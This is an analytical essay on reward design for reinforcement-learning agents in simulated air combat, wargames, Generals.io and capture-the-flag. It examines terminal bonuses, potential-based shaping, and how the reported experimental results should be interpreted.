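Suppose the two aircraft fly straight at each other, each with the other in its sights. At each step, the two gun-snap terms take 0.44 points from the aggressive shooter at 2,500 feet but give it 0.15 at 1,200 feet, so its reward favors closing in. For the conservative shooter, the two terms almost cancel at all three distances. Neither policy resembles Kamikaze, because both are penalized for exposure to enemy fire about as much as they are rewarded for aiming. The aggressive shooter's reward puts more weight on what happens at close range.

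Pope and colleagues report that the aggressive shooter took the shots that did the most damage, even though these could expose it to a counter-manoeuvre. The conservative shooter tried to stay where it could keep scoring, even if each shot did little damage. It also evaded fire more readily at long range, where its penalty is larger. The reward for safety therefore produced a more energetic defence, which readers might not expect from a shooter labelled "conservative".

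The third policy, called Control Zone, rewards position. It aims to stay in an area behind the opponent's tail from which the opponent can't dislodge it. Its reward replaces r_θ with this term:

r_rel.pos. = (θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1

Here φ is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, again as a fraction of 180 degrees, and S(φ) rises from almost 0 when the agent is behind the opponent to almost 1 when the agent is in front. An agent directly behind the opponent and pointing at it receives about +1. In a head-on approach the agent receives about −1, whereas the shooters' r_θ is zero, its maximum. As a result, the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Control Zone's reward also includes the gun-snap and deck terms, as well as terms for closing in from behind and for keeping a minimum distance.

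Comparing the two shooters with each other gives clearer evidence about reward design than comparing either with Control Zone. Both shooters began every training fight with one aircraft already in the other's sights, while Control Zone began half its fights from random positions. Differences between Control Zone and the shooters may therefore come partly from the starting positions used in training. In tests, the aggressive shooter did better from head-on attacking positions and Control Zone did better from neutral ones, as the designers expected.

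The shooters' results also varied with the opponent. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights out of 100 against the most aggressive versions of the full agent and 22 against the most defensive. The aggressive shooter averaged 19 wins against the aggressive versions and 22 against the defensive ones. Each average covers only two or three opponents, and one opponent belongs to both groups, so these differences are weak evidence that either style suits a particular kind of enemy.

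Anyone reusing these rewards should check the signs in the equations. As printed, the red gun-snap term has a minus sign in front of a negative multiplier, so it would reward the agent for being in the opponent's sights. The term for keeping a minimum distance applies beyond about 800 feet instead of within it. The accompanying descriptions present both terms as penalties, the first for being in the opponent's sights and the second for being too close, so the errors are probably in the printing and not in the agent.

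Fighter pilots advised Pope and colleagues on the Control Zone reward, and a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the policies in flight. The team then revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

A fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three should fly the aircraft and could switch up to ten times a second. Its reward used gun-snap multipliers of 5 and −5, which made the damage terms dominant and kept the reward close to how the fight was scored. The three flying policies could therefore specialise without each being a good all-round fighter. Against each opponent, the selector won at least as often as the best single policy did. Black's program similarly chose among unit-level agents, but it predicted the final game score under each agent and picked the one with the highest prediction.

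## End-of-game bonuses and play in the last turns

A real force still needs its units after a battle, but a wargame stops on a set turn and nothing afterwards counts. Black's agents can observe which phase the game has reached, so they can learn to fight differently at the end. Whether they take more risks in the last turns depends on how much losing units late reduces their reward.

### Why late losses become cheap

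Boron, the strength-scaled reward, penalises losses less and less as the game nears its end, whereas the game score deducts the same amount for a loss in every phase.

Suppose blue has 400 points of strength and owns the only city. It then loses 60 of those points, spread over several units so that none leaves the board. The strength ratio drops from 1 to 0.85, which cuts the reward for the city from 24 points a phase to 20.4. With eight phases left, the loss lowers blue's total reward by 8 × 3.6 = 28.8 points, ignoring discounting. The same loss after the last phase would not lower the total, because no city rewards remain.

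The same loss can still cancel points that arrive in the same step. If blue owns the city and red has the last phase, red's final attacks can cancel up to 48 points of city income. Without a city, blue has no such income to lose. Suppose that in this case one of blue's units does 20 points of damage on the last turn and red's reply does 60. The game score falls by 40, but the engineered reward is about 20 if another blue unit acts before red replies and zero if none does. Because this reward is never negative, the side that is already behind has the least reason to avoid losses.

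### The 25-point bonus

Black and Darken say their research shows that the reward's 25-point terminal bonus discourages units from moving into the enemy's attack range on the last turn, but they report no comparison of agents trained with and without the bonus. Black repeats the claim when he presents the equations for units and for Managers, again without data or an explanation.

As printed, the bonus seems unlikely to have this effect, because the agent receives it at the end of every game, whether it wins or loses and however many of its units survive. If moving next to an enemy and staying back would each bring a total of 300 points, the bonus raises both totals to 325. Without discounting, a constant reward at the end of a game of fixed length can't change which policy is best.

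The bonus could matter more if eliminating one side ended the game, because the agent could then influence when it received the bonus. Black's account of the rules mentions no early ending. Pass-Agg also has a rule for moving when all its enemies are defeated, and some training games begin with no red units, which suggests that play continues after one side is eliminated. The highest score of 640 is weaker evidence of this. If elimination ended the game, blue could reach 640 only by destroying the last red unit in the final phase, but that could happen by chance over more than a million games.

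Ending the game as soon as the last enemy unit is destroyed would also give a side that owns the city a reason to leave that unit alive until later. With six phases left, the side would gain 100 points for destroying the unit but give up 144 points of city income.

Discounting gives the printed bonus a slight effect, but in the wrong direction, because losing a unit makes the bonus more valuable. A side with fewer units makes fewer decisions before the end, so it discounts the bonus less. With γ at 0.93 and five turns to play, the bonus is worth about 5.9 points to a side with four units and 8.4 to a side with three. If the program also gives the bonus to a side with no units left, that side should receive it at full value right after its last decision. A weak force with no prospect of other rewards would then do best by losing all its units quickly. None of this discourages a risky move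 on the last turn, when no later decisions remain.

For a Manager, the bonus is worth 13 points at the first of ten orders and 19 points at the first of five. This slightly favours distant areas, because units take longer to reach them, so the Manager gives fewer orders.

### Scaling the bonus by surviving strength

Black and Darken's claim would make more sense if their program multiplied the bonus by the strength ratio, as it does the rest of the reward, but nothing in the printed equation shows that it did. With that multiplication, losing 60 of 400 strength points would reduce the end-of-game bonus by 25 × 0.15 = 3.75 points.

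The table shows how much this loss lowers the reward when it happens at different times. The figures are for a game in which blue owns the only city and makes no further gains in combat. They leave out discounting and any gains that the loss cancels in the same step.

| Phases left | Printed reward | Reward with scaled bonus | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.8 | 32.55 | 60 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 18.15 | 60 |
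| 1 | 3.6 | 7.35 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 60 |

A loss of 3.75 points is small, but it may be enough to prevent the move that Black and Darken describe. A unit that moves next to an enemy on its last action can't also attack. Unless the move captures a city, the unit gains nothing and exposes itself to attack if red has the last phase. When the printed reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either choice, even a small loss can determine which one it makes.

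The same penalty would do little to prevent an unsound attack. In the earlier example, the unit that does 20 points of damage before red replies would still gain a net reward of about 16 points, although the game score falls by 40.

A designer could raise the scaled bonus to 400 points, the side's full starting strength, so that the loss reduces the reward by 60 points at the end of the game, the same amount it takes off the game score. But with eight phases left, the same loss would reduce the reward by 88.8 points, because it would lower both the bonus and the city income. If losses should count equally throughout the game, it is simpler to subtract them directly from the reward.

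### Bonuses that depend on the result

Black's more specialised Manager rewards include bonuses for particular results, and the conditions for these bonuses show how they could affect the last turns.

Occupy-City gives a bonus for owning every city at the end of the game, and Seize-Red-City gives one for still controlling key locations. In the last phase, all the cities together are worth only 24 points in income, so income alone gives a side little reason to protect them. But under Occupy-City, a side can lose the entire bonus if a single enemy unit slips into one city. A Manager that has sent its units elsewhere therefore needs them back in time to block a late raid.

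The Defensive reward has a bonus for preserving a high percentage of the original strength of both the Manager's own units and the whole side. Black doesn't say whether this bonus grows gradually or begins at a fixed percentage. If it began at 80 per cent, a force at 82 per cent would have a strong reason to avoid another fight, but a force at 60 per cent would have no bonus left to protect by being cautious.

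Kill gives its elimination bonus at the end of the game, so an agent receives the same bonus whether it destroys the last enemy in phase 10 or phase 39. A designer who wants a quick victory would have to give the bonus at the moment of elimination.

Training games with no enemies or no cities need separate treatment. In a game that begins without red units, a program could count the enemy as eliminated from the start. If the force ratio that scales Kill's bonus had red's strength in the denominator, the program would also divide by zero. Similarly, in a game without cities, the program could award the bonus for owning all of them. A bonus that every policy receives in such a game does no harm, but it raises the average reward without any improvement in play.

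### How large a bonus changes the plan

A bonus for a particular result changes the best plan only if it exceeds the difference in score between that plan and the next best. In the earlier position with three blue units against two red ones, holding the city scores 100 points, an all-out attack scores 0 and withdrawing scores −120. Only the attack eliminates the enemy. An elimination bonus of 90 points added to the game score leaves holding as the best plan, while a bonus of 110 makes attacking better.

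The next table gives these thresholds for several bonuses, each added separately to the game score. The survival percentages are invented, because Black doesn't state the ones he used.

| Condition for the bonus | Plans that earn it | Bonus needed to change the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| All enemies eliminated | Attack | More than 100 |
| The same, multiplied by blue strength / red strength | Attack | More than 67 |
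| The same, multiplied by red strength / blue strength | Attack | More than 150 |
| All cities held | Hold | No change at any size |
| At least 80% of strength left | Hold, withdraw | No change at any size |
| At least 90% of strength left | Withdraw | More than 220 |

Holding the city leaves blue with 87 per cent of its strength. If the bonus requires 80 per cent survival, blue earns it whether it holds the city or withdraws. Once the requirement rises to 90 per cent, holding the city no longer earns the bonus, so a large enough bonus leads blue to abandon the city.

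Bonuses also interact. If the designer adds 50 points for holding all cities, the elimination bonus must exceed 150 before attacking becomes the best plan. Uncertainty about whether the attack will eliminate the enemy also raises the threshold. Without the city bonus, if the attack eliminated the enemy only half the time but averaged a game score of 0, the elimination bonus would have to exceed 200.

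These calculations leave out discounting. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.93, a bonus that arrives after a Commander's second and last order is still worth 93 per cent of its full value at the first order, but it has almost no influence on the opening moves of a unit-level agent with a large force.

### Rewarding only the final position

An end-of-game reward can also define the whole objective. *Learning Cohesive Behaviors Across Scales for Semi-Cooperative Agents* (Sawtell, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) describes a battlefield game played on a graph, a network of nodes that each represent a patch of terrain. Red and Blue each have ten squads, and both sides move at the same time between neighbouring nodes. Opposing squads fight when they meet on a node, and each side's losses depend on the number of enemy troops there.

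Each side has one or more goal nodes. The designer gives every goal a priority g, which is the share of the force that should ideally stand there at the end. The terminal reward is

R = L × R_goal / (1 + w × D)

R_goal measures how many goals the side occupies, weighting each by the square root of its priority. D is the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn the force's current distribution into the ideal one. The weight w sets how much D matters, and L falls below 1 if the side has lost too many troops.

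Suppose a side has two goals, two moves apart, with priorities of 0.64 and 0.36. If its whole force stands on the first goal, R_goal is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. Reaching the ideal distribution would require 36 per cent of the force to move two nodes, so D is 0.72. With w set to 1 and no heavy losses, the reward is 0.57 / 1.72 = 0.33. Sending just one squad, a tenth of the force, to the second goal raises R_goal to 1 and lowers D to 0.52, which doubles the reward to 0.66, provided no enemy is on that node when the game ends.

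Sawtell and colleagues wanted agents to be able to fall back to positions near their goals if capturing the goals would mean losing too many troops. Under the printed terminal reward, however, a side that falls back earns nothing at the end unless it still holds another goal, no matter how close its troops are or how many survive.

An agent rewarded only for holding a goal at the end of the game must work out its own route, when to concentrate its squads and whether to fight. Timing is also critical, because holding the goal for most of the game earns nothing if the enemy is there at the end. In one experiment, both sides had the same single goal, 12 moves from each starting point. When Blue had a tenth of Red's strength, the trained agents alternated between the goal and a neighbouring node. Red was usually on the goal when the game ended, but Blue sometimes took it when Red mistimed its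 moves. The two sides rarely fought, but when their forces were equal they had to fight for the goal.

In a second experiment, two equal forces had the same main goal, and each also had six secondary goals, three of them shared. Blue tended to take the main goal, while Red settled for nearby secondary goals. Combat was again fairly rare. Sawtell and colleagues attribute this to a reward that penalises a side for its own losses but does not reward it for enemy losses.

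The experiments provide limited evidence of how such agents would play elsewhere. When Sawtell and colleagues changed the goals or starting positions after the second experiment, the agents behaved almost the same way, which suggests that training had fixed the goals' locations in their networks. The trained agents had also received smaller rewards during the game for moving closer to the ideal distribution, so the end-of-game reward can't alone explain their behaviour.

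Sawtell and colleagues at first left out these smaller rewards because they feared agents would always take the shortest path, even when a longer one avoided a heavily fortified node. The terminal reward was enough on small graphs, but on larger ones the agents failed to learn without the additional rewards.

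## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the aim

An agent rewarded only at the end of a game has very little to learn from at first, because random play may almost never win. Adding intermediate rewards, as Sawtell and colleagues did on their larger graphs, is called reward shaping.

An agent may learn to collect the additional rewards instead of winning. Suppose a designer gives a unit 1 point for each step towards an enemy city and nothing for a step away from it. A unit that walks back and forth for 40 decisions earns 20 points without arriving, while one that marches straight to a city five cells away earns 5 points plus the value of the city. In an early experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them indefinitely.

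If the agent lost a point for each step away from the city, it would gain nothing by walking back and forth. Potential-based shaping applies the same correction to any kind of progress.

### Paying for changes in potential

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the program adds this amount to the ordinary reward:

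F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding potential-based rewards leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. The result holds for any potential function, so a designer who misjudges which positions are promising may slow the agent's learning but can't make a bad plan optimal.

A game of three steps shows why. The next table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and invented potentials.

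| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Value at the start of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 17 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | −12 | −10.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −16.2 |
| Total | | | | −10.0 |

The total is minus the potential of the opening state. In symbols, with Φ₀ for the potential at the start and Φ₃ for the potential at the end, the sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

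The potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel, however many steps the game has. The agent can't influence Φ₀, because the starting state is set before it acts. If Φ₃ is always zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Any extra reward the agent receives when its position improves is subtracted again by the end of the game.

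A potential that isn't zero when the game ends acts as a terminal bonus. In the earlier position with three blue units against two red ones, suppose the potential is k points for each point of strength blue has left, and the program doesn't reset it to zero at the end. Holding the city scores 100 and leaves blue with 260 points of strength, while withdrawing scores −120 and leaves it with 300. Without discounting, withdrawing becomes the better plan once k exceeds 220 / 40 = 5.5. If the final potential is zero, holding the city remains the best plan for any k.

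Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the γ in the formula must also be the discount factor the agent uses in training. Suppose an agent discounts at 0.93 and waits in a state with a potential of 100. The correct formula deducts 7 points for each step the agent waits. If the designer leaves out γ, the formula deducts nothing, which gives the agent a reason to linger in states with high potential.

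### What the guarantee covers

The result also follows from the Q-values, the agent's estimates of the return from each action. Shaping lowers the true Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

If two actions are worth 50 and 40 and the state's potential is 30, their shaped values are 20 and 10. The order is the same, so the agent should choose the same action. Ideally, each state's potential equals the return that the best play would earn from there. The best action then has a shaped value of zero and worse actions have negative values, so the agent has very little to work out about the distant future. A good potential is therefore a close estimate of how much each position is worth.

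An agent that stores its Q-values in a table can instead use the guess Φ(s) as its starting estimate for every action in state s. Devlin and Kudenko extend an earlier proof that, given the same experience, this agent makes the same choices as one that starts from zero and receives the shaping reward. The proof covers tables, not the neural networks that most wargame agents use. Shaping is more practical for networks because it is hard to set their starting estimates for every state.

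*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Black's Boron reward is one such change, because its cut-off at zero keeps falls in the score from cancelling rises.

The guarantee limits what a designer can use potentials for. Adding a potential for surviving strength to the game score may help an agent learn sooner that its units are useful, but it can't produce a fully trained agent that gives up a city to save them. The Defensive and Kamikaze rewards are meant to change which plan is best, so a designer can't create them by adding a potential to the game score.

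The guarantee also does not cover learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a humanoid robot, found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. But they were much less sensitive to how they were scaled, so a poorly chosen weight did less harm.

### When several agents learn

If the opponent is also learning, no single policy is always best. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, whether one agent or all of them receive it. When the other players' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem. Shaping doesn't change the agent's best reply, so it can't create or remove an equilibrium.

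Potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two friendly groups must choose between attacking a northern and a southern town, and only a joint attack succeeds. Each group earns 10 points for taking the northern town, 6 for the southern town, and nothing if they attack separately. Both joint attacks are equilibria, because a group that switches alone gets nothing. If the potential is higher near the southern town, the groups will tend to try it more often early in training. Each may then learn that going south is the best reply to the other, and both would then earn 6 points instead of 10.

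In Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, shaping changed how the agents explored and, with it, the joint policy they settled on. They also cite earlier applications in which shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. The quality of the designer's guess therefore matters more with several learning agents than with one.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same expected result, so shaping can't lead the players to a worse equilibrium. But the equilibria may involve different styles of play, and training may stop before the agents reach one.

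These proofs assume that a state's potential stays the same throughout training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the approach to potentials that change while the agents learn.

### Aggression in Generals.io

Two studies tested potential-based shaping in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players compete for territory and forces. Each player starts with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Every cell a player owns produces new units at regular intervals. Castles produce them faster, but capturing a neutral one uses up 40 to 50 units. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army.

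Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate strong human players, using 16,320 recorded games. They then improved it through self-play against its three most recent predecessors. The basic reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Because games last hundreds of moves and their computing power was limited, they added shaping with this potential:

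Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each of the three terms compares the two sides on a logarithmic scale:

term = log(own total / enemy total) / log(maximum ratio)

The maximum ratio is a constant that keeps each term between −1 and 1. Equal totals give zero, and a lead for one side counts as much as the same lead for the other, with the opposite sign.

Suppose the maximum ratio is 2 and each side has one castle and 150 units. If the agent uses 45 units to gain a second castle, the castle term rises from 0 to 1, which adds 0.4 to the potential. Its army falls to 105, which subtracts 0.15. Without discounting, the agent immediately receives a reward of about 0.25 for gaining a castle whose benefit might otherwise show only hundreds of moves later. If the enemy then captures that castle, the enemy leads two castles to one, so the castle term falls from 1 to −1 and the agent loses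 0.8. The printed formula is undefined when a side owns no castles, and Straka and Schmid don't explain how their program handles that case.

The agent trained without shaping quickly became over-aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering its army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could fend it off. The agent trained with shaping built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks, and it won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points.

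The gap was much narrower against the agent trained only to imitate human players, with the unshaped agent winning 68.8 per cent of games and the shaped one 73.6 per cent. Testing only against the imitator might therefore have made shaping seem hardly worthwhile. After further training against a more varied population of opponents, the final agent, zero v3, reached the top 25 on the public ranking of human players.

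Straka and Schmid describe the difference in aggression but give no measure of it, such as the timing of attacks or the number of castles taken. They also don't say whether the potential was zero when a game ended. If it wasn't, a win with a large lead in land, army and castles was worth more than a narrow one, so shaping slightly changed the agent's aim as well as making learning easier.

The final agent sometimes became stuck in one activity. In one recorded game, it kept capturing castles while the enemy attacked it. Castles had the largest weight in the potential, but the study does not show that this weight caused the mistake.

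### Superhuman play from wins and losses alone

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent without reward shaping. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned by playing against the current version of itself, without human games.

Easier starting positions solved the problem of rare rewards by helping the agent find its first wins, while the reward stayed the same and came only from winning. Training began with the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, where even random play sometimes captures one. The distance grew in five stages to 17 to 28 steps, as in a full-size game. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60 per cent of its test games against an opponent that moved at random.

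After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent competed in the public ranking for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Including some later games, it beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 wins to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

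That comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because the new agent also had a different network and far more training. Straka and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on smaller boards of 18 by 18 cells. Eight runs shared the same settings. Four used only the win/loss reward, and four added shaping with this potential, in which each fraction is limited to values between −1 and 1:

Φ = 0.3 × log(army ratio) / log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(land ratio) / log 1.3

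The potential leaves out castles. Its first term reaches its maximum when the agent's army is 1.6 times the enemy's, and its second when the agent has 1.3 times as much land as the enemy. The discount factor was 1 and the potential was zero at the end of every game, so the shaping rewards added up to a constant and did not change optimal play.

The next table compares the two kinds of run by Elo rating, a scale on which a 150-point lead means winning about 70 per cent of games.

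| | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | About 5,000 | About 10,000 |
| Average lead of the shaped runs | About 150 Elo | About 90 Elo |
| Games won by the shaped runs against the unshaped ones | 75% | 65% |

The shaped runs were behind the unshaped runs on average for the first 1,500 iterations, and they were ahead in all four pairs only from iteration 2,500 to 6,000. The average lead after 48 hours came almost entirely from two pairs, in which the shaped run was still ahead by 152 and 219 points. The other two pairs were practically level, with differences of +2 and −1. Four pairs are too few to show whether every unshaped run would eventually catch up.

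Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage would shrink further with more training. Based on their settings, each of these runs took about 2.6 billion game turns, while the superhuman agent trained for about 40 billion. They didn't train a shaped agent for that long, so nobody knows whether shaping would have made the superhuman agent stronger, weaker or just quicker to train.

The aggression in the 2025 study may have come from limited training rather than from rewarding the agent only for winning. The 2026 agent had the same reward and beat the best human players, which it could hardly have done with attacks that a competent defender can stop. It used 672 processor-hours of training, while the 2025 agent trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor. Gathering an army and attacking is a simple plan that wins against weak opponents, and an agent could easily discover it long before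 learning to build up its land and castles.

Other causes are possible. The 2025 agent started from human play and faced a small pool of opponents, so its attacks may have kept earning rewards for longer. Straka and Schmid don't give their discount factor. A value below 1 would make an early win worth more than a late one, which favours quick attacks however long the training lasts. The 2026 agent had no such incentive. The 2026 test measured only playing strength, so it doesn't show whether the unshaped runs went through an aggressive stage.

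If a wargame agent attacks recklessly because reckless attacks earn the most reward, more training will only make it better at them, and the designer has to rewrite the reward function. If the agent is reckless because it hasn't finished learning, a heavier penalty for losses may leave it too timid when fully trained. Potential-based shaping is the safer choice when the designer can't tell which is the case or can't train the agent for longer.

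### Rewards for single events in capture the flag

Shaping can also target one part of a game at a time. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, did this at the US Naval Research Laboratory with a simulated contest between two robot boats. The attacker tries to take a flag from the defender's base and carry it home, and the defender tries to tag the attacker first. For the defender, the main points are:

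- +2 for tagging the attacker before it takes the flag
- −1 if the attacker takes the flag, and +1 for tagging it afterwards
- −2 if the attacker gets the flag home
- −2 for leaving the playing area

The defender trained against two scripted attackers, an easy one that follows a fixed route and a hard one that dodges the defender. Besides the game points, the defender received a reward that rose as it approached the attacker, a penalty that grew as it approached the boundary, or both.

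The boundary penalty sped up learning more against the easy attacker, because it kept the defender near the middle of the field, where that attacker always passed. The reward for approaching the attacker worked better against the hard one, which could slip through the gaps left when the defender stayed in the middle.

With both the approach reward and the boundary penalty added, the defender often chased the hard attacker out of bounds and lost points. Making the penalty about twice as large as the approach reward could correct this. A designer who tunes each reward separately therefore still has to test them together.

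Shaping also lowered the defender's final score against the hard attacker by about 20 per cent, until Kliem and Dasgupta doubled the rate at which the rewards changed with distance. True potential-based shaping can't lower a fully trained defender's best score. Kliem and Dasgupta say they used the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but their equations for the two rewards depend only on the current distance. If these equations define the potential Φ, the lower score came from incomplete training. But they may define the reward itself, which would mean the defender earned reward at every step for staying close to the attacker, whether or not it made a tag.

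The shaped rewards were most useful when the defender had to face both attackers. When training switched at random between them, the unshaped defender hadn't settled on a policy after 800,000 steps, but a defender with both additions at double steepness learned to play well against each. When the defender trained against one attacker and then the other, the unshaped version got worse against the first while learning to play against the second, but the shaped version kept its skill against the first.

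Kliem and Dasgupta also tried a reward for saving energy, which favours stopping or keeping a steady course over changing speed or turning. This reward depends on the action as well as the state, so it isn't potential-based and can change which behaviour is optimal. With this reward, the defender facing the hard attacker stopped near its own flag and barely moved. It let the attacker take the flag, then tagged the attacker on its way out, which earns 0 points (−1 + 1) instead of the 2 points for an early tag.

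The defender's score fell by 50 to 60 per cent. Kliem and Dasgupta still conclude that a designer can add such an objective without significantly degrading performance, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The experiment is better evidence that a reward for economy can produce a recognisable static defence.

### Rewards for squad tactics

A designer may want one agent to learn several styles and switch between them. Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, trained a squad of five game characters to fight a single stronger opponent. In each training game, the squad received one of four tactical labels and a small extra reward at every step for behaviour that matched it:

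- **Surround** rewards positions to the sides of the opponent.
- **Aggressive** rewards closeness to the opponent.
- **Flank** rewards positions at 60 to 120 degrees from the direction the opponent faces.
- **Retreat** rewards distance and penalises being within 8 units of the opponent.

Nair and Karim cite the theory of potential-based shaping, but the rewards they list depend on where the squad stands, not on the change in a potential. The theory's guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged therefore doesn't apply. That guarantee would have been a drawback for them, since the labels were supposed to make different behaviour optimal.

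The first training run collapsed after about 1.6 million steps. The squad had been learning to retreat from an opponent that was also scripted to keep away, so both sides backed off and the squad collected rewards without fighting. At its original size, the retreat reward could cancel another reward for staying near the opponent. Nair and Karim halved the retreat reward and stopped using the Retreat label against opponents that themselves retreat, and the next run finished without collapsing.

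In the final tests, a small language model, Mistral 7B, read a summary of the battle every five seconds and chose the label. The next table compares this squad with one trained without labels or their rewards, across 100 games against each opponent.

| Opponent | Wins without labels | Wins with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive: charges the nearest character | 8% | 8% |
| Evasive: keeps its distance | 90% | 93% |
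| Balanced: switches between tactics | 11% | 24% |

The language model chose Surround 83.8 per cent of the time, with little variation between opponents. Encirclement works well against an enemy that runs away. Against one that charges, it spreads out a squad that should be concentrating its attack, and the squad with labels lasted an average of 67 seconds before the game ended, compared with 78 for the other squad.

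Nair and Karim present the language model as the only difference between the two squads, but the squads also trained on different rewards. The higher win rate against the balanced opponent could come from the training, from a nearly constant preference for Surround or from the model's choices. As future work, they propose a test with the label fixed on Surround, which would help separate these explanations.

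## Testing whether the reward produced the intended behaviour

Testers stop the training and run the agent through new games because a reward curve doesn't show how the agent plays. In 2024, Black did this for every agent he trained, running each one through 10,000 to 100,000 games and recording the final scores. These scores are nearly all the evidence of what his rewards achieved.

Red followed the Pass-Agg script throughout, and the agent under test played blue. When Pass-Agg controlled both sides in ten-phase games with two to four units each, blue averaged 69.0 points, perhaps because it moves first. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the two sides played equally well, and a blue agent that averages 20 points in these games has done worse than Pass-Agg would have.

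### Seven rewards for Managers

Black tested each Manager in 10,000 games on 10×10 boards, each from a new random starting position. The games lasted up to 40 phases and had zero to two cities. He also tested five scripted Managers. Prioritized-City, the best of them, sends its units to the nearest city, preferring unoccupied cities to red ones and red ones to blue ones. Balanced does much the same but attacks the nearest enemy before returning to a blue city.

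| Manager | Average game score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Occupy-City | 53.0 | 6.4 |
| Trained on Seize-Red-City | 23.1 | 6.4 |
| Trained on Boron | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Trained on Defeat-and-Capture | −30.4 | 6.3 |
| Trained on Defensive | −52.1 | 6.2 |
| Trained on Kamikaze | −63.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on Kill | −86.2 | 6.0 |
| Prioritized-City script | 195.2 | 6.4 |
| Balanced script | 167.5 | 6.6 |
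| Hold script | −50.7 | 6.1 |
| Seize-Red-City script | −52.2 | 6.1 |
| Killer script | −54.1 | 5.8 |

The standard error estimates how far an average might be off because of the particular games in the test. The standard error of the difference between two agents is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Defensive and Kamikaze differ by 10.9 points, with a standard error of √(6.2² + 6.0²) = 8.7. A difference is usually convincing only if it exceeds about two standard errors, so this one could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were 10.9 points, each agent would need to play about 25,000 games for that difference to reach two standard errors.

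Seven agents make 21 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance. Three standard errors, or about 27 points, is a safer threshold. Occupy-City's lead over every other trained Manager exceeds it, as does Boron's lead over Defeat-and-Capture. The order is doubtful within the following pairs, whose gaps are between 21 and 24 points: Seize-Red-City and Boron, Defeat-and-Capture and Defensive, and Kamikaze and Kill.

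The ranking broadly fits the behaviour each Manager was rewarded for. City points matter a lot in a 40-phase game, and the two Managers rewarded for taking cities came first, while the two rewarded for destroying the enemy came last. Boron's result is harder to explain because it scored 53 points less than Occupy-City, even though it follows the game score more closely and its Manager trained for 10 million steps instead of 5 million. An agent may learn a simple goal such as reaching a city more easily than a balance between several goals.

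The best script outscored the best trained Manager by 142 points, slightly more than the 139 points between the best and worst trained Managers. The choice of reward therefore affected scores about as much as whatever kept the trained Managers from matching a simple script. Black didn't report how Pass-Agg would have scored in the same games without a Manager, which would have been a useful comparison.

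### How much depends on the training run

These standard errors cover only chance variation between test games. Training results also vary by chance, since an agent starts with random network weights and explores at random. Black appears to have trained only one Manager on each of the seven rewards, so his results can't separate the effect of a reward from that of a lucky or unlucky training run.

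An earlier experiment in the dissertation gives some idea of how large this variation might be. He trained five Managers on the same Boron reward, each on its own set of ten starting positions, and tested each on that set for 100,000 games.

| Training run | Boron Manager | Pass-Agg without a Manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 692.1 | −19.9 | 712.0 |
| 2 | 671.1 | −63.7 | 734.8 |
| 3 | 580.4 | 162.1 | 418.3 |
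| 4 | 13.3 | −117.2 | 130.5 |
| 5 | 493.1 | 262.9 | 230.2 |

Each Manager's average has a standard error of about 3 points, but the five averages have a standard deviation of 278. Part of this spread arises because some sets of positions were harder than others. Subtracting the script's score on the same positions roughly corrects for this, but the differences still range from 131 to 735 points.

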